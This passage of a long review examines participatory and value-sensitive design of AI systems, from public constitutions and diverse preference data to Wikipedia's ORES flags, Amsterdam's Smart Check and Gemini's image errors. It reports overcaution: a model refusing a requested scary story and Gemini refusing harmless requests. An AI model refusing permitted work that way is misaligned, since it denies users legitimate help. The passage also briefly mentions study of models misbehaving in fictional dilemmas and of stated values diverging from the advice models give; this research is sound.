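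The two models did about equally well at mathematics and general knowledge, and paid raters found them about equally helpful. The raters' harmlessness scores differed by 22 points, enough for one model to win about 53 per cent of comparisons. The paper calls this scale "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model the raters judged less harmful.

On a test based on opinion polls, answers from the model trained on the public's constitution resembled Americans' political views slightly less than the other model's answers did. The difference was 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the model refusing more often to give opinions. The test does not measure whether a model behaves as people asked. The participants had asked for impartiality, so a model that declined to give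 political opinions may have been closer to what they wanted than one that expressed views like theirs.

A written principle can also have effects that its supporters did not intend. The public's constitution included the principle of choosing the response that is "least scary". When a tester asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on that constitution refused, while the other model began a story about a girl alone at home. The principle's proposer may have been thinking of menacing robots rather than ghost stories. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) reports that nobody had yet investigated how closely models follow specific principles in their constitutions.

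Interviews might catch such misunderstandings earlier. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes Moral Graph Elicitation, a method in which a language model helps interview people about the values that matter in a particular situation. The process then reconciles those values into a target that the participants endorse. A participant asked when a chatbot should avoid being scary could have mentioned fiction.

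### Preference data from more varied raters

Developers who want to train a model on ratings rather than written principles need to know who gave each rating. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links ratings to profiles of 1,500 English-speaking participants, including census-representative samples from Britain and the United States. Many of the rated conversations are about contested values and issues. Researchers can use the profiles to calculate what a particular group preferred and give that group's ratings more weight.

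Recruiting varied raters does not help if they all have to choose among similar answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a model offers four secular replies, a religious rater has to pick one, and the data will record a preference the rater does not really have.

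The team, mostly from Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers written to express different values, and 21 language models responded to the same prompts. People in every country varied widely on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from valuing security to valuing self-expression. The models' English answers fell almost entirely at the secular, self-expressive end and matched only 41 per cent of people's scores. Some models gave more traditional and security-minded answers in Hindi. The main analysis excludes cases where participants picked an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3, a Meta model, so it may exaggerate the difference between people and models.

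Zhang and colleagues got more varied answers by simply asking one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The average share of answer sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with at least one security-minded response rose from 30 to 53 per cent.

They then tested whether the variety improved training. Using PRISM's prompts, they trained two Llama models to express each of the four values in turn. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, fine-tuning hardly helped, and the trained models expressed the target value better than the untrained ones only about half the time. With the more varied answers from a single model, they did so about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4o chose the preferred training answers and judged the results in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of the candidate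 answers. The experiment shows that a model can learn traditional values from suitable data, but not that people who hold those values find the resulting model better.

The team used the same method to collect a new dataset, Community Alignment, with paid human raters.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
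| Median conversations per rater | 6 | 26 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The last row matters most for minorities. If only one person rates each prompt, researchers cannot tell whether two groups disagree about the same answers. With ten raters per prompt, they can make a rough comparison, but a group that makes up a tenth of the raters will contribute only one opinion per prompt on average. Raters also explained 44 per cent of their choices, and these explanations can reveal reasons that are not clear from the choices alone. The dataset has subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in each of the five countries, but this does not ensure that Dalit people in India or Roma people in Italy are well represented.

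### Training on one group's ratings or words

Ali and colleagues tested whether it matters whose preferences a model learns. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated answers to prompts about gender on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. They trained seven small models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and white or Black participants, with equal amounts of data in each pair.

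The choice of raters made a small but consistent difference. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored about 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'.

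These scores came from GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than white participants did, so the two groups apparently defined emotional awareness differently or had different thresholds for it. A lower score from GPT-4o-mini may mean that the model trained on Black participants' ratings wrote worse answers, or that GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness more as white participants do. Human experts agreed with its scores 85 per cent of the time, but this doesn't show which explanation is right unless we know whose standards the experts shared. The experiment shows that models learn different behaviour from different raters, but the team would have had to ask Black users to find out which behaviour serves them better.

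Raters within each group were also far from unanimous about toxicity. Their agreement was between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A model trained on "women's ratings" therefore learned from many women who disagreed with one another.

Toxicity depended more on how Ali and colleagues handled disagreement among raters than on whether they used women's or men's ratings. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained model, while training on the majority's verdict reduced it by 0.158. The team concludes that disagreement is useful information and that inclusive methods improve safety.

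Part of this advantage could come from having more data, since about three people rated each answer and a majority vote reduces their ratings to one. But averaging also leaves one number per answer, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating, with a reduction of 0.229. This supports the view that majority voting discards useful information. It does not show that minorities benefit, because an average also hides who disagreed. Training only on answers that raters agreed about did worst, with a reduction of 0.039, but it used much less data because raters disagreed about some 85 per cent of the answers.

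The experiment also measured a tension between two values. Training for low toxicity alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, but training for low toxicity and emotional awareness together reduced it by only 0.159. The combined training did not produce a significantly larger gain in emotional awareness.

A community can also contribute its own descriptions of harm. *WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2023) uses stereotypes that 295 LGBTQ+ adults reported had hurt them. It turns their answers into 45,540 pairs of sentences, such as "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the anti-LGBTQ+ sentence the higher probability, so a score of 50 would mean no overall tendency either way.

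Felkner and colleagues fine-tuned 16 models, all small and now old, on about four million sentences from either US news coverage of LGBTQ+ issues or tweets about them. The average bias score fell from 66.49 to 57.22 with the news and to 49.52 with the tweets. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on a community's own words reduces bias more than fine-tuning on journalists' words about it.

The average of 49.52 is close to the ideal score of 50 because scores well above and well below 50 offset each other. Scores after training on tweets ranged from 36.73 to 70.31, and half of the models now attached the stereotypes more readily to straight or cisgender people. The models' average distance from 50 was 16.5 points before training, about 9.2 after training on news and 7.5 after training on tweets. Both sources therefore helped, but the tweets' advantage over the news is much smaller by this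 measure than by average score.

The comparison also confounds who wrote the text with what it argued. The team found the tweets through hashtags, many of them from campaigns against anti-transgender laws, and did not verify that the writers were LGBTQ+. Supportive tweets by straight people might have worked just as well. The benefits were smaller for groups such as non-binary and asexual people, and for non-binary people, training on news worked better than training on tweets. Felkner and colleagues suggest labelling the text by subgroup and balancing it, which would give each subgroup within the community equal weight.

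### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

The largest developers have also consulted the public about models already in use. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to contentious prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, by having a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec.

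The participants agreed with this model about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the Spec. The figure is also an average across all participants, so it would still be 80 per cent if 5 per cent of them agreed with the Spec only 40 per cent of the time and the rest agreed about 82 per cent of the time.

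OpenAI decided what to do with the resulting proposals, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting others on grounds of principle or feasibility. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company updated its guidelines on generating political content. It did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant, and it left disagreements among participants for later research. The report does not compare a model trained on the old Spec with one trained on the new. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a continuing investment.

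A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), shows more clearly what happens to minority opinions. It published the criteria that participants had rated or written for 986 prompts. The full version keeps conflicting criteria, while the condensed version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt. According to the paper, the condensed version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives".

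For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list included a request to explain the Islamic context. The condensed list dropped this request but kept a suggestion to use simple analogies, though a reader in Senegal might well have chosen differently.

The team then had about 980 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the answer that better met the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. The condensed list matched the crowd's overall ranking in 76 per cent of comparisons, and the full list in 75 per cent. The discarded criteria may still be important. If they mattered mainly to a few people, they would hardly affect the overall ranking, so this test could not detect their loss.

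### Who judged the results

The experiments differ in whether the people whose values they used had any part in judging the outcome.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Who or what judged the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Anthropic's constitution or the public's | Benchmarks and paid US raters |
| Zhang and colleagues | Variety of the candidate answers | GPT-4o |
| Ali and colleagues | Raters' social group and the handling of disagreement | GPT-4o-mini |
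| Felkner and colleagues | News articles or tweets | Sentence pairs based on a survey of LGBTQ+ people |
| Hitzig and colleagues | Answers rewritten with or without the crowd's criteria | Earlier participants and new ones |

Felkner and colleagues let a community define the test, but no community member read what the retrained models wrote. Hitzig and colleagues asked people, including many who had supplied the criteria, to compare texts, but they rewrote answers instead of retraining a model. The experiments are therefore good evidence that different values in training lead to different output, but very weak evidence that the groups consulted benefit. None of them followed a group's members to see whether people who read the output treated those members differently.

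### Whether stated values govern behaviour

A model may endorse a value when asked about it but disregard it in practice. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested this with 4,941 situations in which someone wants advice. A model first stated whether good advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral about each of ten values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. It then wrote the advice, and another model identified the values the advice expressed.

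The match between statement and advice was poor. GPT-4o scored 0.45 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while random labels scored about 0.30. Reasoning step by step before answering lowered GPT-4o's score to 0.42. On a sample of about 500 situations, reasoning also lowered the scores of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, but slightly raised that of Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o's reasoning often mentioned values, such as power and achievement, that its advice left out.

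These scores probably overstate the inconsistency. A short reply cannot express ten values, and the scoring counts silence about a value as neutrality. A model whose stated aim was to encourage tradition would lose marks for sensible advice about a late train that didn't mention tradition. The judging model also made mistakes. Its agreement with human annotators was about 0.62, where 1 is perfect.

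Even so, the result weakens one piece of evidence for public constitutions. Huang and colleagues noted that when testers asked about the principles in the public's constitution, the answers of the model trained on it tended to agree with them, while the other model's did not. A model whose answers support treating everyone equally may still give the name Maria to the struggling student in a story. Rakshit and colleagues got better results by checking and rewriting the finished advice than by correcting the reasoning that led to it. A developer concerned about portrayals should likewise examine the stories themselves.

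Other experiments show that training can affect behaviour well beyond the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut a model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents that explained Anthropic's constitution also helped. Training on cases resembling the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. The experiments concerned a model's own conduct, not how it portrays people, but training on portrayals could have similarly narrow effects. A developer who trained a model on sentence pairs like those in WinoQueer might get a perfect score without changing how the model writes stories about queer people.

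## Field evidence from systems in public use

None of these experiments studied a model in everyday use, and field studies of language models built with value-sensitive design or similar methods are scarce. The best evidence about what happens after release comes from other AI systems, including a tool that flags suspicious edits on Wikipedia, a model that screened welfare applications in Amsterdam, Google's image generator and two speech projects. These systems differ from a chatbot that describes people, some greatly.

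### Flags on Wikipedia edits

Wikipedia volunteers check recent edits and revert (undo) bad ones. They cannot read everything, so they often rely on clues about the editor. Edits made without an account appear under an IP address, and the names of registered editors who have not created a profile, called a user page, appear in red. Newcomers and unregistered editors do break more rules on average, but the philosopher Paul de Laat argues that reviewers overuse these clues and scrutinise well-meaning people unfairly. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021) call these people "overprofiled" and examine whether an algorithm helps or harms them.

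The algorithm, ORES, scores edits for likely damage. A tool called RCFilters displays its scores as coloured marks beside each edit: yellow for "maybe damaging", orange for "likely damaging" and red for "very likely damaging". The study covers 23 language editions that used the tool between January 2019 and March 2020.

Because the thresholds for the colours are arbitrary, researchers can estimate a mark's effect by comparing edits just above a threshold with edits just below it. Comparing all flagged edits with all unflagged ones would show little, because the flagged edits are worse. Suppose the orange mark appears at a score of 0.6. An edit that scores 0.601 is about as bad as one that scores 0.599, but only the higher-scoring edit gets the mark. If reviewers revert edits just above the threshold much more often than those just below it, the mark is the likely cause. Economists use this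 approach, called a regression discontinuity design, to compare people who barely passed a test with people who barely failed.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues used edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold. They counted an edit as reverted if somebody other than its author undid it within 48 hours, and they fitted the equation

log odds of a revert = a + b × d + τ × F + c × d × F.

Here d is the score's distance from the threshold, and F is 1 for a flagged edit and 0 otherwise. The term a varies by language edition, while b and c account for how higher-scoring edits are reverted more often even without a flag. The remaining jump at the threshold, τ, is the effect of the flag.

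On English Wikipedia, the estimated chance of a revert rose from about 6 to 17 per cent at the yellow threshold, from 25 to 47 per cent at the orange one and from 73 to 80 per cent at the red one. People who worked with ORES wanted humans to make the final decisions, and humans did decide whether to revert flagged edits. But a coloured flag could still nearly triple the rate at which they rejected edits of almost identical quality.

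The effect also varied with the type of editor.

| Threshold | Editor | Reverted just below | Reverted just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Yellow | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Orange | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Orange | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Yellow | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Yellow | Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

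Just below the orange threshold, reviewers reverted edits by unregistered editors more than twice as often as similarly scored edits by registered ones. The gap fell from 18 percentage points to under 6 just above the threshold. This fits the idea that flags make reviewers notice bad edits by people they would otherwise trust.

At the yellow threshold, flagging had the opposite effect on editors without a user page, who are mostly new. It widened the gap between them and editors with a page from 1.6 to 10.7 points. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that reviewers may not have been treating this group unfairly before flagging, and the small initial gap supports this. ORES is biased against unregistered editors and those without user pages, so its bias may outweigh any benefit to people who were not overprofiled. The team could not confirm this explanation. At the higher thresholds, the team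 found no clear difference between editors with and without pages.

The red flag increased the odds of a revert more for unregistered editors than for registered ones. This result is less reliable because bots on some language editions automatically revert edits at the red-flag threshold.

The gap between unregistered and registered editors shrank because reviewers reverted more edits by both groups, especially registered editors. The team also looked at contested reverts, which a third editor later undid. For unregistered editors at the orange threshold, the contested share of reverts fell from 3.08 to 2.81 per cent, which the team takes as evidence that flags made reverts fairer. But among 1,000 such edits, reverts would rise from 335 to 502, and contested reverts from about 10 to about 14. An unregistered editor whose edit was flagged was therefore somewhat more likely to have it reverted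 and then restored by a third editor.

The estimates apply only to edits near the thresholds. The team also tried to compare Wikipedia before and after ORES was introduced, but the rate of reverts fluctuated too much. Halfaker, who created ORES, co-wrote the study, and the Wikimedia Foundation helped fund it, although the data are public.

The study tests flags, not value-sensitive design, because it has no comparison with a tool built without consulting anyone. It also examines edits rather than portrayals of people, though the same method could be used to study portrayals. Suppose disability organisations help a hospital build a checker that scores its chatbot's introductions for condescension and highlights any above 0.7. Comparing introductions just above and just below 0.7 would show whether nurses rewrite the highlighted ones, and patients could say which versions they prefer. To test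 the consultation itself, the hospital would need a second checker built without the organisations, and would have to assign wards to one or the other at random. Researchers could study Wikipedia in such detail because its edits are public and its operators logged the scores and thresholds, whereas conversations with chatbots are mostly private.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation, a job done by caseworkers. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations find no wrongdoing. The city was trying to do better than the national government, which had used an algorithm to find fraud in childcare benefits. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the national government resigned over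 the scandal in 2021. This account comes from *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center.

The city took most of the precautions experts recommend. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 variables, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project. *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the public Algorithm Register, also lists assessments of its effects on privacy and human rights. Staff were trained not to trust the model too much. One employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigation,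 another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

The city also consulted the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. After the council objected to variables such as year of birth, the developers removed them. But in March 2022 the council advised the city to abandon the whole experiment. It argued that processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform connected with the city, the council was also worried that the city used algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

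The platform concludes that participation "played a crucial role" in development. Council member Anke van der Vliet remembers that "everyone was against it". Both accounts can be true, because the council influenced which variables the model used but not whether the city tested it. If the city had applied dams and flows with the council as one of its groups, the council's opposition would have made Smart Check a dam.

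Making Amsterdam's welfare fraud model fair required a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original model by nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
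| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against Dutch applicants on the third measure and against everyone else on the other three. If two groups differ in how often an investigation is warranted, no model that wrongly flags anyone can equalise all four measures. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

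On that measure, the original model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women. The caseworkers had the opposite biases, against women and Dutch nationals. The team then reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among applicants who had not. This nearly eliminated the difference by nationality in tests on earlier applications, which had no consequences for the applicants. It also made the model less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

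The city then ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model in 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports, Smart Check now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. Investigations increased, although the city had wanted fewer, and the share that proved justified barely changed. According to a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

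These accounts are hard to reconcile, partly because the sources differ on whether caseworkers also screened the applications during the pilot. If they didn't, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' results from an earlier period. The bias figures may also be less certain than they look. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 20 per cent of 800 female applicants and 16.4 per cent of 800 male applicants, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6 per cent of the time.

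Lighthouse Reports plausibly attributes the extra investigations to the model's threshold, which was probably too low because more than half of the cases in the training data warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of beneficiaries. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer people, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The project's staff had wanted about another year to improve it. The city council accepted the decision the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000 by the city's estimate, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

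The city tested Smart Check, found problems and stopped before it affected many people, which could count as a success for responsible development. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the system, points out that the city then went back to caseworkers whom its own test had found to be biased. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objects to the system's purpose and asks why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply, a question that a team committed to design justice might have started with.

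The reweighting used to correct Smart Check worked on stored applications but apparently failed on new ones. A language model that passes tests on a fixed set of prompts could fail in the same way with real users. Smart Check's error rates don't measure how chatbots portray people, because it produced risk scores and its possible harms were mainly allocative.

### Gemini's false historical pictures

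Google's Gemini raises questions of representational justice because it generates images of people. Google added this feature in February 2024. DailyAI's *Google pulls Gemini's image generator feature after controversial results* (2024) reports that within three weeks, users found it was depicting both the US Founding Fathers and Nazi-era German soldiers as racially diverse. Morris's *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024) reports that critics including Elon Musk called Google "woke". Google then paused the generation of all images of people.

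In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice-president at Google, gives the company's explanation. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when somebody asked for football players or a person walking a dog, because its users are all over the world. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan apologised, promised extensive testing before the feature returned, and advised people to rely on Google Search for current events. Google began letting users generate pictures of people again in August 2024, initially for paying users and with a newer image model.

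Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that some critics saw a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a well-meant but imperfect attempt to show variety. Both interpretations could be right, since Google's staff may have acted in good faith and also cared so much about one kind of error that they neglected another.

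Images of a racially mixed Nazi army are inaccurate, and they also hide the regime's racism, so anyone who cares about recognition should object to them too. Raghavan's rule calls for variety when a request leaves the matter open and accuracy when it specifies a person or a period. This seems sensible, though it doesn't settle cases in between, such as "a typical doctor in 1960". Removing the adjustment altogether would not have produced neutral pictures either, as the scarcity of women in generated images of judges shows.

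Raghavan does not say how often the feature made such mistakes, or whether Google had consulted historians or any of the groups it wanted to include, so the episode is weak evidence for or against consulting communities. It does show that correcting one representational harm can cause another, which could also happen in a language model. A few dozen test requests for historical scenes would probably have revealed the problem before release.

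### The US order against "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. One of its examples is an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

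The order rejects diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a threat to reliable AI. It defines DEI to include suppressing facts about race or sex, "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", and concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

Supporters of Trump's executive order on "woke" AI argue that the government should not spend public money on models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. The order applies this principle only to federal procurement and advises the government to hesitate before regulating private products. When Trump signed it, he said that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Critics find the order unclear. Brookings, a Washington think tank, asks what freedom from DEI means in practice and says it surely cannot mean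 that algorithms must favour discrimination.

The two parts of the order can conflict. A truthful answer about what psychologists have found with the Implicit Association Test has to discuss unconscious bias. A developer who made the proportion of women among judges in AI-generated pictures match the real one would make the pictures more accurate, but would also be adjusting sexual representation. However, the order tells officials to let vendors disclose their ideological judgments, for instance by publishing system prompts or specifications, so a company that wrote its guidelines with Dalit organisations and published them might comply.

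The detailed rules have been milder than the rhetoric. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to request from vendors an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of bias tests. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance expires after two years unless the administration extends it. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance does not prohibit any particular model.

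In late 2026 the order was still in force, but agencies were wording its requirements differently. The Department of Energy issued instructions in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, proposed a contract clause that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia criticised. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the "unbiased AI principles" among the disputed points.

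Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the GSA's revised clause, effective 19 October, mostly dropped that phrase and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to ensure factual answers. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a Pentagon memo of 20 October described compliance with the White House's directives as mandatory but gave its departments templates they could adapt.

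None of these documents reports whether the models agencies buy have become more accurate or changed how they portray people. The order matters here because it constrains design. A developer who consults a community about its portrayal may now also have to convince a federal buyer that the result is neutral.

### Speech recognition under community control

A speech recogniser does not describe anybody, but a system that mishears a group's speech makes its members harder to quote and can make them look inarticulate in a transcript. Researchers measure this with the word error rate:

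(wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken.

If somebody says 20 words and the transcript gets three wrong and omits one, the rate is 4 / 20, or 20 per cent.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori nonprofit, collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days in 2018, when some 2,500 people read phrases aloud. In 2024 Nvidia, whose chips and software Te Hiku had used, reported that Te Hiku's speech recogniser was 92 per cent accurate for Māori and 82 per cent accurate for speech that mixed Māori and English. If accuracy means the share of words without an error, that is about 8 and 18 errors per 100 words. As a supplier, Nvidia has an interest in reporting good figures, and an average can conceal worse results for elders or people with regional accents. Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian rather than the owner of the recordings, which is why its licence is strict.

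Speakers of African American English can already use commercial speech recognisers made for English. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and found an average word error rate of 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, later worked with Google to record about 600 hours of African American English from speakers in 32 states. Under the terms announced in 2025, Howard kept ownership of the dataset and control over its licensing, and planned to give historically Black institutions access first. Google could also use the recordings to improve its products. The announcement did not include error rates from before and after any such improvement.

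A speech recogniser's measured error rate can depend on who writes the correct transcripts. In African American English, "he be working" means that he works regularly. If a recogniser writes "he is working", it has changed the meaning, but this won't count as an error if the transcriber made the same change. Members of the community are more likely to notice the change, so control over transcripts may matter as much as ownership of recordings.

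Both projects show that a community organisation can set the terms on which others use its data. Their approach applies less well to portrayals, because members of a group may disagree about which description of them is right, while a speaker can usually say which words she meant.

### Who could stop the systems

The cases differ in who controlled the system and in what researchers or operators measured after release.

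| System | Who could stop or change it | Published measurements after release |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's flags | Reviewers for their own screens, and developers, who adjusted thresholds partly after community feedback | Reverts and contested reverts by type of editor |
| Smart Check | The alderman and city council, while the Participation Council could only advise | Wrong flags by group and the number of investigations |
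| Gemini's pictures of people | Google | No error rates in its explanation |
| Māori speech recognition | Te Hiku Media | Share of speech transcribed accurately |
| Howard's speech recordings | Howard for access to the data, Google for its own products | No error rates in the announcement |

The people most at risk from Wikipedia's flags, Smart Check and Gemini could not stop these systems. Unregistered editors could not switch off a reviewer's flags. Welfare recipients' representatives opposed Smart Check 20 months before the alderman ended it, partly because they expected the discrimination that later worried him. Google acted on Gemini within weeks, but under pressure from some of the most prominent people in the industry. A federal agency can suspend a model under the GSA's clause, but no group portrayed by the model has that power.

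Te Hiku has by far the most control, but its accuracy figures include no comparison with a recogniser that an outside company built from similar data. Wikipedia has the best causal evidence, but the people most vulnerable to the tool studied had little influence over it. These cases therefore do not show whether community control improves the result. The measurements also cover only what the systems and their operators did, not how unregistered editors felt about a revert, whether a wrongly flagged applicant trusted the city afterwards, or what anyone came to believe about history from Gemini's images of soldiers.
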